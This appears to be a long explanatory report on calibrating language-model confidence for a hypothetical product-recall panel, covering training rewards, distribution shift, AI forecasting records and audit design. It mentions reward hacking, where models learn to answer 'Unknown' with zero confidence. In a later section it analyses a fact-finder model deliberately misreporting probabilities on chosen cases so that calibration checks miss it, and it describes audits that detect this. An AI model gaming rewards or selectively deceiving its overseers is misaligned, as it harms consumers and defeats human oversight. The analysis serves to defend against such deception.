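| Reward | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
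| Right or wrong only | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
| With the Brier penalty | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |
| With twice the Brier penalty | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |
| With the logarithmic penalty | 20.2% | 6.2% | 2.0% |
| Brier penalty only | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

With the double penalty, accuracy fell by about a sixth on the easy questions and by more than half on the hard ones, as the theory predicts. Some of the hacked models had learned to answer "Unknown" with a confidence of 0. These models are perfectly calibrated but useless, so a supplier who reports a low ECE after this kind of training should also report accuracy.

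The theory describes which behaviour earns the highest reward, but training doesn't always produce that behaviour. The double penalty did almost no harm on one set of mathematics questions but reduced accuracy to nearly zero on another. A reward that passes the test can also lower accuracy. When Tan and colleagues used one such reward, the formula of the Behavioral Alignment Score, accuracy on the easier questions of the second mathematics set was 33 per cent, compared with 53 per cent for the plain reward.

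The recall panel's question leaves little room for this kind of hacking, because the panel names the claim. A model that has to give the probability that a defect caused the injury cannot swap in a claim that is certain to be false, so the Brier penalty is enough by itself. *Narrow Decision Models*, by Antunes, Schmith and colleagues at the software company Softplan (2026), adds that a developer who knows the outcomes can minimise such a penalty directly. This has the same best solution as rewarding sampled attempts, without the random variation of sampling. If the panel asked the model to name the cause *and* give a confidence, the choice of reward would matter again.

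### Numbers the model rarely writes

Even a good reward can only teach a model about the confidence values it states during training. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, sampled answers from three open models before this training. Fewer than 5 per cent of the answers came with a confidence below 0.5, and wrong answers also came with high confidence.

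The strength with which training raises or lowers a given number is

(probability of writing it) × (its expected reward − the average expected reward)

Suppose an answer has a 0.3 chance of being right, and the model states 0.95 confidence in 99 per cent of its attempts and 0.30 in the rest. The Brier penalty is much lower on average for 0.30, but training pushes the model towards 0.30 about 25 times more weakly than if it stated the two numbers equally often.

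After training with Damani and colleagues' reward, Qwen3-8B's confidence responded too little to difficulty. Its accuracy was 39.1 per cent lower on a hard mathematics test than on an easier one, but its average confidence was only 9.7 per cent lower.

Wang and colleagues therefore add a step before the rewards. They sample 50 answers to each question and give each answer a target confidence halfway between the question's success rate and 1 if the answer is right, or 0 if it is wrong. If 30 of the 50 are right, the right ones get 0.8 and the wrong ones 0.3, so the average is still 0.6. They then pick equally many examples for each target and train the model to write those numbers. The model learns the reasoning only from right answers, so that it doesn't copy mistakes.

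The next table shows averages over eight mathematics tests and eight non-mathematics tests. *Rewarding Doubt*, by Bani-Harouni and colleagues, is another method from 2026. In this comparison, it starts with a model that has already learned to answer and trains only its confidence, using a capped logarithmic penalty.

| Training of Qwen3-8B | ECE, mathematics | ECE, other tests | AUROC, mathematics | AUROC, other tests |
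|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right or wrong only | 31.5% | 51.5% | 0.73 | 0.64 |
| Rewarding Doubt | 16.9% | 24.0% | 0.81 | 0.70 |
| Rewarding Doubt, with the extra step | 14.3% | 18.9% | 0.87 | 0.74 |
| Damani and colleagues' reward | 14.5% | 31.2% | 0.82 | 0.69 |
| Damani and colleagues' reward, with the extra step | 8.6% | 18.2% | 0.86 | 0.71 |

The extra step helped all five reward methods that Wang and colleagues tried, and accuracy rose slightly on average. Used alone, it improved the ECE on the other tests but made the ranking of answers there worse than before any training (AUROC fell from 0.66 to 0.61).

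These are large improvements, but the starting figures were very bad. An ECE of 18 per cent would still be far too high for the recall panel, because its guaranteed limit of ten times the ECE would be 1.8 per case, while recalling every product never costs more than 1 per case.

### What the model learns to track

In all these experiments, trained confidence is much better on questions like those in the training data. Yax, Palminteri and Oudever (2026), in *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition*, offer an explanation. They trained ten small open models to predict their own accuracy on multiple-choice questions about science, medicine and arithmetic. The models made each prediction before answering, without reasoning first. The researchers took the trained prediction from a simple readout of the model's internal activity instead of having the model state it in words.

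Before training, the models' written confidence had almost no correlation with their accuracy (0.04). Afterwards the trained readout had a correlation of 0.73, on topics that the training had left out. (Part of the difference may come from the change from words to a readout.)

Yax and colleagues then compared the trained number with two quantities. One was accuracy, the probability that the model gave to the correct option. The other was *output consistency*, which measures how far the model concentrates on any one option:

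consistency = 1 − (entropy of the option probabilities) / ln(number of options)

Consistency is 0 if the model spreads its probability evenly and 1 if it puts all of it on one option. It can differ sharply from accuracy. A model that gives 97 per cent to a wrong option and 1 per cent to each of three others, including the correct one, has a consistency of about 0.88 but an accuracy of 0.01.

On arithmetic, where the test questions closely resembled the training questions, one model's trained confidence had a correlation of 0.99 with accuracy and 0.84 with consistency. On medical topics absent from the training data, the correlations were 0.81 with accuracy and 0.94 with consistency. When models were trained on arithmetic, their confidence followed accuracy on new arithmetic questions but consistency on science and medicine. Across 38,581 test questions, the further a question was from the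 training data, the more closely confidence followed consistency.

On questions similar to its training data, a model seems to learn how well it does on each kind of question, much as an outside observer could. On other questions, its stated confidence reflects how consistently it gives the same answer. This is useful because a capable model is usually right when its answers are consistent, but it is misleading when the model consistently makes the same mistake. On the medical questions, the model in the example never predicted an accuracy below the 25 per cent expected from random guessing, although it did worse than that on many questions because it kept choosing the same wrong option.

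When the recall panel asks about an unfamiliar type of product, high stated confidence might show little more than that the model would repeat its answer, which the panel could learn by asking several times. Yax and colleagues tested only small models on questions answered without reasoning, so the pattern may be weaker in models that can check their work.

### Models that return only probabilities

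TypeSafe AI released Jev in September 2026. A user gives Jev a text or a record and a question with fixed answers, and it returns a probability for each answer but no text. The recall panel would give it the injury file and ask a yes-or-no question about the defect. TypeSafe says it trained Jev for calibration but has not published the method. *TypedBench* (2026) points out that TypeSafe's own evaluation compares Jev with the average of two leading language models, not with the truth.

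Li and colleagues compared Jev with sixteen alternatives as judges of other models' answers. Across 4,850 judgements, Jev was right 1.7 percentage points less often than OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, at less than a two-hundredth of the price. It was about as accurate as GPT-6 Astra when the verdict was evident from the text, but less accurate when reaching the verdict took reasoning. On a test of difficult reasoning, knowledge, mathematics and code, Jev scored 78.6 per cent and GPT-6 Astra scored 93.1 per cent.

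Jev's confidence mostly indicated which of its verdicts were less reliable. When it gave a verdict a probability of at least 0.9, it was right 94.7 per cent of the time, and GPT-6 Astra was right on 94.4 per cent of the same items. On the remaining items, Jev was right 67.7 per cent of the time and GPT-6 Astra 75.0 per cent. A user could therefore accept Jev's confident verdicts and send the other items to GPT-6 Astra. With a cut-off fixed in advance, this combination was 0.9 percentage points more accurate on new pairs than GPT-6 Astra alone and cost 41 per cent as much.

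Jev was overconfident when something misled it. When the worse answer in a pair was more elaborately written, Jev was wrong on 26 of the 151 pairs (17 per cent) where its confidence was between 0.90 and 0.95. A calibrated judge would be wrong on 5 to 10 per cent. On general answers with no source text to check them against, Jev's average confidence was 0.91, but it agreed with the human labels only 53.5 per cent of the time. Two of OpenAI's chat models did no better on these answers.

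Calibration also depends on the form of the question. In *Evaluating and Benchmarking the System One Model Jev*, Deußer, Ramamurthy and colleagues (2026) gave Jev and Qwen3.8-27B, an ordinary open model, the same questions from 37 public datasets. For Qwen3.8-27B, they read the token probabilities of the permitted answers.

| Form of question | ECE, Jev | ECE, Qwen3.8-27B |
|---|---|---|
| Choose one of several options | 0.028 | 0.063 |
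| A single yes-or-no question | 0.052 | 0.113 |
| Many yes-or-no questions about one text | 0.168 | 0.119 |

These figures pool all the answers, so the largest datasets dominate. When each dataset counts equally, the two models are nearly equal, at 0.074 and 0.075. Training for calibration therefore gained little over reading an ordinary model's probabilities in the right way. *Typed Decision Models* (Tang and Zheng, 2026) reviews 28 early papers and reaches a similar conclusion about accuracy. None of the papers had shown that this kind of interface is more accurate than a comparable model's token probabilities.

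In the last row of the table, Jev gave the claims an average probability of 0.209, but only 4.1 per cent were true. This should worry a panel with a low threshold. If the panel asked about a dozen possible causes one at a time, it might get numbers above 0.1 for most of them. Asking Jev to choose among the causes would force the probabilities to add up to 1. But Tang and Zheng cite one study in which separate yes-or-no questions, rescaled to add up to 1, were much better calibrated than a direct choice.

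Jev's numbers need correcting too. Tang and Zheng review a study of road-crash reports in which Jev put the average frequency of the recorded features at 4.8 per cent, while human readers found them in 2.7 per cent. A recalibration map cut the calibration error on new reports by more than two-thirds. In another study, swapping the descriptions attached to the names "yes" and "no" lowered Jev's AUROC from 0.815 to 0.581. A recalibration map could not correct this effect of wording, because the order of the cases had changed.

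Jev also rounds its probabilities to two decimals, and in 2.4 million answers none was below 0.01. A panel that counted a missed defect as 99 times worse than an unnecessary recall would recall any product whose probability of a defect was 0.01 or higher. If it used Jev's probabilities without correcting them, it would recall every product.

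## Does calibration on tested cases carry over to new ones?

An analyst fits a recalibration map, or measures the expected calibration error (ECE), on past cases with known outcomes, but the panel uses the fact-finder's probabilities on new cases. If the new cases differ from the old ones, which statisticians call *distribution shift*, a model that was well calibrated on the old cases may be poorly calibrated on the new ones.

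### A new mix of cases, or a new meaning for the same number

Suppose the fact-finder gave 1,000 past reports a probability of 0.05. Of these, 800 concerned kettles, where defects caused 2 per cent of the injuries, and 200 concerned toasters, where defects caused 17 per cent. Defects therefore caused 16 + 34 = 50 of the 1,000 injuries, so the 0.05 was calibrated.

A second manufacturer sells mostly toasters, and its 1,000 injuries rated 0.05 involve 200 kettles and 800 toasters. Defects caused 4 of the kettle injuries and 136 of the toaster injuries, the same rates as before. That makes 140 in total, so the 0.05 should now be 0.14, which is above the panel's threshold of 0.1. This is *covariate shift*, in which the mix of cases changes while the rate for each kind stays the same.

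In *conditional shift*, the rate changes for the same kind of case. Suppose the first manufacturer starts buying a cheaper thermostat, and defects now cause 6 per cent of the kettle injuries and 51 per cent of the toaster injuries. The reports read the same as before and the mix hasn't changed, so the fact-finder still gives 0.05, although the right number is now 0.15.

*Importance weighting* corrects for covariate shift without any new outcomes. The analyst gives each old case a weight:

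weight = share of this kind among the new cases / share of this kind among the old cases

Each kettle gets a weight of 0.2/0.8 = 0.25 and each toaster gets a weight of 0.8/0.2 = 4. The old cases include 16 defective kettles and 34 defective toasters, so the weighted number of defects is 16 × 0.25 + 34 × 4 = 140, out of a weighted total of 1,000. The analyst has calculated the defect rate of 0.14 from the first manufacturer's records and a count of the second manufacturer's products.

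Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify*, state the general rule:

average loss on the new cases = average over the old cases of (weight × loss)

For any loss, including the Brier score, the weighted average over the old cases equals the average over the new ones, because each kind of case contributes its new share times its average loss, and the new share is the old share times the weight. A map fitted to the weighted old cases is therefore also the best map of its type for the new ones.

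The rule works only if each kind of case keeps its rate and every kind among the new cases also appears among the old ones. If the second manufacturer sells hairdryers and the first never did, the old cases contain no hairdryer outcomes to weight. Large weights also make the estimate noisier, because 200 toaster reports now represent 800. A common measure of this loss of precision is the effective sample size, which is the square of the sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares. Here it is 1,000²/3,250, so the 1,000 weighted cases give about as much precision as 308 unweighted ones.

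Weighting does nothing about the thermostat. The mix of products is the same as before, so every weight is 1.

### Why the new reports alone are not enough

Perhaps a cleverer method could detect the change from the new reports themselves. Afrin and Shihab prove that no method can guarantee this. Suppose the new reports all look the same to the fact-finder. In one possible world, a quarter of the injuries trace to a defect, and in another, three quarters do. The old records and the new reports are identical in both worlds, so any method must return the same number q in both. Its errors are |q − 1/4| and |q − 3/4|, which add up to at least 1/2, so at least one of them is 1/4 or more. Returning 0.5 makes both exactly 1/4. (With rates of 0 and 1 instead, the same argument gives an error of at least 1/2.)

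The result rules out a guarantee, though a method may still do well in practice. Anyone who promises calibration on new cases needs either some outcomes from those cases or a reason to believe that the rates have stayed the same.

The overall rate among the new cases is enough to set a minimum for the ECE, which can't be smaller than the gap between that rate and the average stated probability. If the fact-finder's probabilities average 0.30 at the second manufacturer and defects caused 45 per cent of the injuries there, the ECE is at least 0.15.

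A matching overall rate is very weak evidence that calibration has carried over to new cases. Afrin and Shihab give the example of a calibrated model that assigns a probability of 0.25 to half the cases and 0.75 to the other half. On the new cases, the outcome occurs in 75% of those given 0.25 and 25% of those given 0.75. The overall rate is still 0.5, but the expected calibration error (ECE) has risen from 0 to 0.5.

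### Moving a correction to another task

Afrin and Shihab also measured how well a recalibration map fitted on one task works on another. They had thirteen language models act as judges, each stating the probability that another model's answer was correct. The answers came from eight domains, including school mathematics, computer code and summaries of conversations, with 40 questions in each. They tested 1,176 transfers from one domain to another.

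The main set has 448 transfers from eight small judges. Each map fitted on another domain used 24 answers from that domain, while each map fitted on the new domain used only 16. Every map was tested on 24 further answers from the new domain, and a transfer counted as harmful if the corrected probabilities had a worse Brier score on those answers than the raw ones.

| Correction | Fitted on | Average change in Brier score | Share of transfers that did harm |
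|---|---|---|---|
| Platt scaling | Another domain | −0.052 | 0.34 |
| Temperature scaling | Another domain | −0.147 | 0.13 |
| Platt scaling | The new domain | −0.136 | 0.12 |
| Temperature scaling | The new domain | −0.171 | 0.09 |

Sixteen local outcomes were more useful for calibration than 24 from elsewhere. Temperature scaling also carried over much better than Platt scaling. The difference between 0.13 and 0.09 is well within the uncertainty, as the 95 per cent interval for the 0.09 runs from 0 to 0.24.

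The averages make correction look more effective than it was because the raw probabilities were so bad, with a mean Brier score of 0.414. The best correction brought the score to about 0.243, only slightly better than the 0.25 that would come from always answering 0.5.

Calibration fitted on other domains seemed to do more harm to judges whose raw probabilities were better. For four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, Platt scaling fitted on other domains did harm in 55 per cent of transfers. Claude Sonnet 4.5, the only leading commercial model in the audit, started with a Brier score of 0.232. Platt maps from other domains raised that score by 0.052 on average, while maps fitted on 16 local answers lowered it by the same amount. Afrin and Shihab call the trend suggestive because this result covers only one model and 56 transfers.

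Importance weighting made no difference on these tasks. A simple program could tell one domain's questions from another's almost perfectly, so the domains had hardly any similar cases to reweight. On artificial data built to meet its conditions, importance weighting did lower the Brier score, from 0.324 to 0.256.

The audit is limited because most of the judges were small models, the answers they judged came from even smaller ones, and everything was in English. Each test used only 24 answers, so a single transfer shows very little. The 1,176 transfers also reuse the same questions and judges many times, so they provide much less evidence than 1,176 independent tests would.

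A milder shift can also spoil a correction. Dai, Teehan and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning LLMs with Human Uncertainty*, corrected models' forecasts of future events using settled questions from Metaculus, a forecasting site, and Polymarket, a prediction market. They tested the corrections on later questions from the same two sites and on 3,208 Kalshi questions on similar topics. The table gives the ECE.

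| Model | Test questions | Raw | Platt | Isotonic | New calibrator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | Same sites | 0.111 | 0.079 | 0.040 | 0.046 |
| Qwen3-32B | Kalshi | 0.097 | 0.148 | 0.141 | 0.059 |
| Qwen3-8B | Same sites | 0.164 | 0.094 | 0.054 | 0.050 |
| Qwen3-8B | Kalshi | 0.116 | 0.146 | 0.152 | 0.061 |

Platt scaling and isotonic regression helped on the original sites but made things worse on Kalshi. The new calibrator, a small language model, helped on both. It takes the question as well as the forecast as input, and it was trained on human forecasts as well as outcomes. Platt scaling and isotonic regression use only the forecast probability, so they adjust a 0.8 on Kalshi the same way as a 0.8 on Metaculus, which is probably why they failed on Kalshi.

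The calibrated forecasts were still not very informative. On Kalshi, the new calibrator lowered the larger model's Brier score from 0.238 to 0.228, not far below the 0.25 it would get by always forecasting 0.5.

### The record of AI forecasters

Those were small models, and the best AI forecasters do far better. Questions about the future are a good test of whether skill carries over, because nobody knows the answers when the model gives its forecast.

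The Forecasting Research Institute reported in July 2026 that several AI systems had probably matched superforecasters on ForecastBench. Its tests for a difference in accuracy between each system and the superforecasters gave p-values of 0.41 for the leading system, Cassi's, and between 0.14 and 0.16 for systems from xAI and Google DeepMind. Equally good forecasters would often differ by this much, but these results don't prove that the systems are as accurate as the superforecasters.

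The comparison is also indirect, because the superforecasters last gave forecasts in 2024 and the newer AI systems answered different questions. The institute adjusts for differences in difficulty, but warns that this adjustment becomes less reliable with time. Dominus points out that the superforecasters' published index fell by 4.7 points in four months because the index's reference point had moved, even though their adjusted score had not changed.

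Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, has further objections. Before the July results, some superforecasters quoted in its *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* observed that many questions concern weather, sport and finance, where quick access to data is a large advantage. Developers also enter many systems, so one may eventually pass the human mark by luck. The company's *Not So Fast* adds that even some questions from the prediction markets, such as whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record, mostly require looking up data.

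Metaculus has people and AI systems forecast the same questions in the same season, so the adjustment isn't needed. Wilson (2026) reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that a team of ten professional forecasters beat the ten best bots, also scored as a team, by an average of 0.26 points per question, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.935). The professionals' lead had been 20.03 points in the second quarter of 2025 and 1.25 in spring 2026. The 95 per cent interval for spring 2026 ran from a 4.87-point lead for the professionals to a 2.37-point lead for the bots (*FutureEval Spring Results*).

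However, the best bots are not typical. A team of all 274 bots in the summer season lost to the professionals by 12.08 points per question, and four of the ten professionals beat every individual bot.

Robert de Neufville, a forecaster who works with an AI forecasting company, wrote in 2025 that the best language models couldn't compete with the best people on social and political questions. In *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026), he says the models are now close.

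These scores reward resolution as well as calibration, so parity doesn't show that events to which any AI system gives a probability of 0.05 happen 5 per cent of the time. The scores also cover ordinary questions about whether something will happen. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that AI systems did much worse on conditional questions a year ago.

### Forecasts of AI progress

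Alexander calls AI a forecasting anomaly because methods that work well on other subjects have kept failing on it. In the summer of 2026, leading human and AI forecasters gave a 5 per cent chance that AI would solve a Millennium Problem that year. These are seven mathematics problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars each in 2000, and six were still open.

On 8 September, OpenAI announced that about 10,000 AI agents had solved the Millennium Prize problem on the Navier–Stokes equations in 88 hours (*AI helps tackle Millennium Prize problems, but prizes remain unclaimed*, Daily Baltic, 2026). In November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, used its model Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, another Millennium Prize problem (*An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, Understanding AI, 2026). The communities behind the proof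 checker Lean and its library Mathlib certified the proof as correct (*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026).

If an event happens after a forecaster gave it a 5 per cent chance, that doesn't refute the forecast. A calibrated forecaster who gives 5 per cent to each of twenty events should expect one of them to happen. The outcome is still evidence in favour of a rival who said 50 per cent, with a likelihood ratio of 10, because the rival gave it ten times as much probability. But one such result needn't discredit a forecaster who has made hundreds of good forecasts.

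Repeated errors in the same direction are harder to attribute to chance than a single error. If twenty independent events each have a 5 per cent chance, four or more of them will happen only about 1.6 per cent of the time. The same kind of test works for forecasts of quantities. A forecaster's median should be too low about half the time, so ten independent outcomes would all exceed their forecast medians about once in a thousand tries.

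*Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened. FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems, and LiveCodeBench Pro is a set of competitive programming problems.

| Forecast | Forecaster | Predicted | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| When AI solves a problem like the Millennium Problems | Over 1,000 AI researchers (median) | About 2054 | 2026 |
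| FrontierMath score, end of 2026 | Todd | 32% | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro score, end of 2026 | Todd | 23% | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of software task that AI completes 80% of the time, end of 2026 | Most forecasters | 3 hours | Reached in April 2026 |
| OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined yearly revenue, end of 2026 | Superforecasters | $90 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 |

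Todd had also given AI a 7 per cent chance of solving a major open problem by the end of 2027. The median expert surveyed for *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) gave AI a 60 per cent chance of solving a Millennium Problem, or substantially helping to solve one, by 2040. Spread evenly, that is about 4 per cent a year, close to the figure from the summer of 2026.

The rows of the table are not independent. AI improved faster after 2024 than before, and Todd attributes his own early errors partly to doubting that the faster trend would last. A forecaster who misjudged that trend would be too low on mathematics, programming and revenue, so five misses may be little more evidence than one. Repeated misses over time are better evidence, because forecasters can correct themselves after each one. Alexander writes that the top forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year.

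Some forecasts predicted faster AI progress than occurred. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, checked their own scenario of very rapid progress and found that measurable progress had run at about 65 per cent of the predicted pace, an estimate they later raised to about 75 per cent. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares forecasts with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. The tasks that AI could complete according to benchmark projections were 33 to 41 times as long as those the companies found it could complete in their own work. As Todd notes, forecasters were right that AI would not yet have large effects on employment or economic output.

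The evidence supports the conclusion that forecasters with excellent records on other subjects systematically underestimated how soon AI would gain new capabilities, but it doesn't support a rule that forecasts of AI are always too low. Conversely, Nardo (2026) argues in *Forecasting alpha is running out* that people who predicted AI's technical progress well did much worse on politics and culture. A forecaster's record is good evidence about the subjects it covers, but it may not carry over to others. We should assume the same of a fact-finder until someone has tested it on the new subject.

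### Questions that nobody can check

Every record so far comes from questions that someone later settled. The recall panel may also ask about a product that burned to ash, where no investigator will be able to establish the cause. Developers can't train or test on the outcomes of such cases, so the impossibility result applies in full. Yax and colleagues found that a model's trained confidence on unfamiliar questions may mostly follow how consistently it gives the same answer.

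The errors discussed so far were unintentional, but a model could also mislead the panel deliberately and choose where to do so. This could happen if the manufacturer supplies the fact-finder and has tuned it to protect the manufacturer's most profitable product, or if training has left the model with an aim that a recall would obstruct.

Take 10,000 reports on which the fact-finder would be perfectly calibrated. In 100 of them, the probability of a defect is 0.95, and the model states 0.05 instead. Each of these numbers is wrong by 0.90, so the ECE rises by

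(100/10,000) × 0.90 = 0.009

That is a smaller error than nearly any in the published tests of language models. Suppose another 2,000 reports honestly received 0.05, and defects caused 100 injuries among them. With the 95 injuries from the first 100 reports, the total is 195 in 2,100, or 9.3 per cent. An analyst with every outcome would notice the gap between 5 and 9.3 per cent, but it would look like ordinary overconfidence. A recalibration map would turn the 0.05 into 0.093, which is still below the panel's threshold, so the panel would continue to leave all 2,100 products on sale.

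The panel's swap regret is zero because recalling all 2,100 products would have led to an even larger loss. But on the 100 chosen cases the panel loses 855, while recalling those products would have meant a loss of 5. Errors of this kind barely change the average, so an average record can't rule them out. If the model misreports only in cases whose outcomes nobody will learn, the measured ECE doesn't change at all.

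### Random audits and a second fact-finder

One reply is that the panel can pick cases at random after the fact-finder has given its probabilities, and pay for a full investigation of each, instead of relying on an average over all cases.

A random audit of all the reports is inefficient. A sample of 300 from the 10,000 would include about 63 rated 0.05. About six of those injuries would trace to a defect, while the panel would expect three if the model were calibrated, and that difference could easily be due to chance.

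An audit of high-stakes cases is much better at detecting the false numbers. Suppose all 100 false numbers concern products that could kill someone, and that 500 reports on such products received 0.05. Defects caused 95 of the injuries in the 100 cases with false numbers and 20 in the other 400, or 115 in total. If the panel investigates 50 of the 500 cases at random, it should find about 11 or 12 defects. If 0.05 were the correct probability for all 500, the panel would expect to find two or three, and would find eight or more less than 1 per cent of the time.

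The panel can also give the same reports to a fact-finder from another developer. If one assigns a case a probability of 0.05 and the other assigns it 0.95, the panel knows to send investigators there before it has any outcomes. The disagreement doesn't prove that either fact-finder is miscalibrated, since two calibrated fact-finders can differ when they draw on different information.

Both measures make selective misreporting much harder to hide, but they have limits. A second fact-finder trained on much the same text may make the same mistakes, and one from the same supplier may have the same reason to mislead, so agreement between the two is weak evidence in these cases. Audits work best against a model that misreports many times. If misleading the panel once is enough, an audit of one case in ten has a 10 per cent chance of including that case, and the result may arrive after the decision.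 A model that can identify which causes no investigator could ever establish can also limit its false numbers to those cases, where an audit has nothing to compare them with.

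## How can calibration be checked when outcomes are few, hidden or changed by the decision?

An audit produces outcomes, but the panel also has to know how many it needs. Suppose a calibrated fact-finder gives n cases the same probability p. The observed frequency then has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/n), and it falls within 1.96 standard errors of p about 95 per cent of the time. To shrink that margin to d, the panel needs

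n = p(1 − p) × (1.96/d)²

Confirming a stated probability of 0.90 to within 3 percentage points takes about 384 cases, and confirming a stated probability of 0.01 to within half a point takes about 1,520. A manufacturer that establishes the cause of fifty injuries a year would need nearly eight years to collect 384 outcomes, even if the fact-finder rated every one 0.90.

Each of these figures covers a single stated probability. Checking ten levels (0.05, 0.15 and so on up to 0.95) with a margin of 3 points at each takes about 7,150 cases, and checking them separately for each of five types of product takes nearly 36,000. Enough cases also have to fall at each level. If only 2 per cent of reports receive a 0.90, the panel has to wait for 19,200 reports to get the 384 it needs.

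A record with no defects gives only a rough upper limit on the defect rate. Suppose the fact-finder rates 3,000 products as practically certain to be sound, and investigators find no defect in any of them. If the true defect rate were 0.1 per cent, this would still happen about 5 per cent of the time. The record makes rates well above 1 in 1,000 unlikely, but it doesn't show whether the rate is 1 in 2,000 or 1 in a million.

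The recall panel needs far fewer cases to check whether the true rate is above or below its threshold than to check every probability level. Suppose it investigates 200 randomly chosen reports rated 0.05, and the fact-finder passes if 12 or fewer of the injuries trace to a defect. The fact-finder would pass about 80 per cent of the time if the true rate were 5 per cent, but only about 3 per cent of the time if it were 10 per cent. A pass therefore reassures only deciders whose threshold is 0.1 or higher.

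### What a perfect model scores by chance

ECE needs a lot of data because it averages the sizes of the gaps between predicted and observed rates, so chance errors in opposite directions can't cancel. If a perfectly calibrated model is tested on 300 cases spread evenly over ten bins, each bin has 30 cases. The average size of a chance gap is about 0.8 standard errors, which is 0.07 for the middle bins and 0.03 for the two at the ends. The average over all ten bins is about 0.06, so an ECE of 0.06 on 300 cases is no evidence of miscalibration.

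The part of the ECE due to chance shrinks with the square root of the number of cases. Reducing it to 0.005, the ECE that would keep the panel's loss below 0.05 per case, takes about 40,000 cases. For a fixed number of cases, it grows with the number of bins. With 100 bins of three cases each, the same perfect model would have an average ECE of about 0.19. With all 300 cases in one bin, it would be about 0.02, but a single bin misses every error that cancels out overall.

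A supplier who quotes an ECE should therefore give the number of cases, the bins, and the score that a calibrated model would get on the same test. An analyst can easily estimate that score by drawing random outcomes using the stated probabilities, computing the ECE, and repeating this a thousand times.

ECE can also jump when the predictions barely change, and more data doesn't fix this. Gopalan and Hu illustrate the problem with two kinds of case. Suppose defects caused all the injuries from metal products and none of those from plastic ones, and the two kinds are equally common. A fact-finder that rates every case 0.5 has an ECE of 0. If it instead rates the plastic cases 0.499 and the metal ones 0.501, its ECE rises to 0.499, even though its ratings now separate the two kinds perfectly. With binning, the result depends arbitrarily on the number of bins. An odd number of equal-width bins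 puts both ratings in the middle bin and gives an ECE of 0, while an even number puts a boundary between them and gives an ECE of nearly one half.

One repair is the *smooth calibration error*. ECE is the largest average of w(p) × (y − p) over all weighting functions w with values between −1 and 1. The smooth version allows only functions whose values change by no more than p does. In the example, the weights for 0.499 and 0.501 can differ by at most 0.002, and the error is about 0.0005.

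### Why no measure can promise everything

The smooth error is easy to estimate from a sample, but a small value doesn't directly limit how much a decider can lose. Bairaktari and colleagues prove that, for deciders who use the exact probabilities, no measure can both be easy to estimate and directly limit this loss. The calibration decision loss, for example, provides the limit but is hard to estimate.

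Their proof uses a perfectly calibrated model whose probabilities are spread evenly between 1/3 and 2/3. The decider acts like the insurer who sets aside a fraction of each possible claim and loses the squared distance between that fraction and the outcome. However large the sample, practically every case has a different probability, such as 0.41732. A swap rule can therefore replace each probability with 0 if that claim turned out false and 1 if it turned out true, which reduces the decider's loss to zero in hindsight. Without the swaps she loses at least (1/3)² = 1/9 on every case, so her swap regret on the sample is at least 1/9.

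A measure that limits every decider's regret must limit hers on this sample too, so it has to read at least 1/9. But the model is perfectly calibrated, and a measure that worked on samples would approach 0 as the sample grew. (The proof covers measures that an analyst computes directly on the sample, as people do with ECE.)

Rounding the numbers before acting on them removes the obstacle. If the insurer rounds to the nearest tenth, hundreds of cases share the number 0.4, and no swap rule can treat them differently. An analyst can then estimate the earlier limit of twice the ECE for deciders who use the rounded numbers. Even with the best choice of bins, halving the estimation error takes about eight times as many cases. Bairaktari and colleagues designed a measure that needs only a little over four times as many, and they proved that no measure can do much better.

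Other researchers had kept the exact numbers and allowed only swaps that preserve their order. Bairaktari and colleagues found in experiments that such a measure stopped tracking swap regret when the best swap changed the order. They prefer rounding because the decision-maker controls it, whereas nobody can guarantee that a model's errors will preserve the order.

A supplier and a panel should agree on a rounding grid before the test, test the rounded numbers, and use the same rounded numbers for decisions. The grid should suit the decision threshold. With a recall threshold of 0.1, rounding to the nearest tenth would turn 0.06 into 0.1 and trigger a recall, but rounding down to a multiple of 0.05 never moves a number across the threshold. A supplier who tests to the nearest 0.05 and then advertises probabilities to three decimals is claiming more precision than the test supports.

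### Outcomes that nobody records

All these calculations assume that the panel eventually learns what happened. Suppose the manufacturer establishes a cause only for products it recalls, because those come back to its laboratory. Out of 1,000 reports, the fact-finder rates 400 at 0.40 and 600 at 0.05. The panel recalls the 400 products and finds that defects caused 160 of the injuries, or 40 per cent. The ratings look perfectly calibrated on the recorded outcomes, but the panel can't tell whether defects caused 5 per cent of the other 600 injuries or 15 per cent. Researchers call this the *selective labels* problem. Banks have it too, because they can observe repayment only by people they lend to.

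The outcomes that are observed can also be unrepresentative. Suppose an engineer persuades the panel to recall 60 of the 600 products rated 0.05 because they look suspicious to her, and 18 of them turn out to be defective. That is 30 per cent, six times the stated rate. But if only 12 of the other 540 are defective, the total is 30 out of 600, which matches the 0.05 rating.

Random audits solve both problems. The panel gives every report a known chance of a full investigation, then weights each investigated report by 1 divided by that chance. For example, it might audit 10 per cent of 500 reports on ordinary products and find 2 defects, and audit 50 per cent of 100 reports on dangerous products and find 5. The estimate is 2/0.1 + 5/0.5 = 30 defects among the 600 reports. The chances can differ between groups, but if a group has no chance of an audit, its number of defects stays unknown.

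An audit's net cost is lower than the investigators' bill because the investigations also uncover defects. If an investigation costs 0.6, in the unit where an unnecessary recall costs 1, then the 200 investigations in the threshold test cost 120. At a true rate of 5 per cent, they uncover about ten defects that the panel would have left on sale, which saves 90 and reduces the net cost to 30. At a true rate of 15 per cent, they uncover about 30 defects and save more than they cost.

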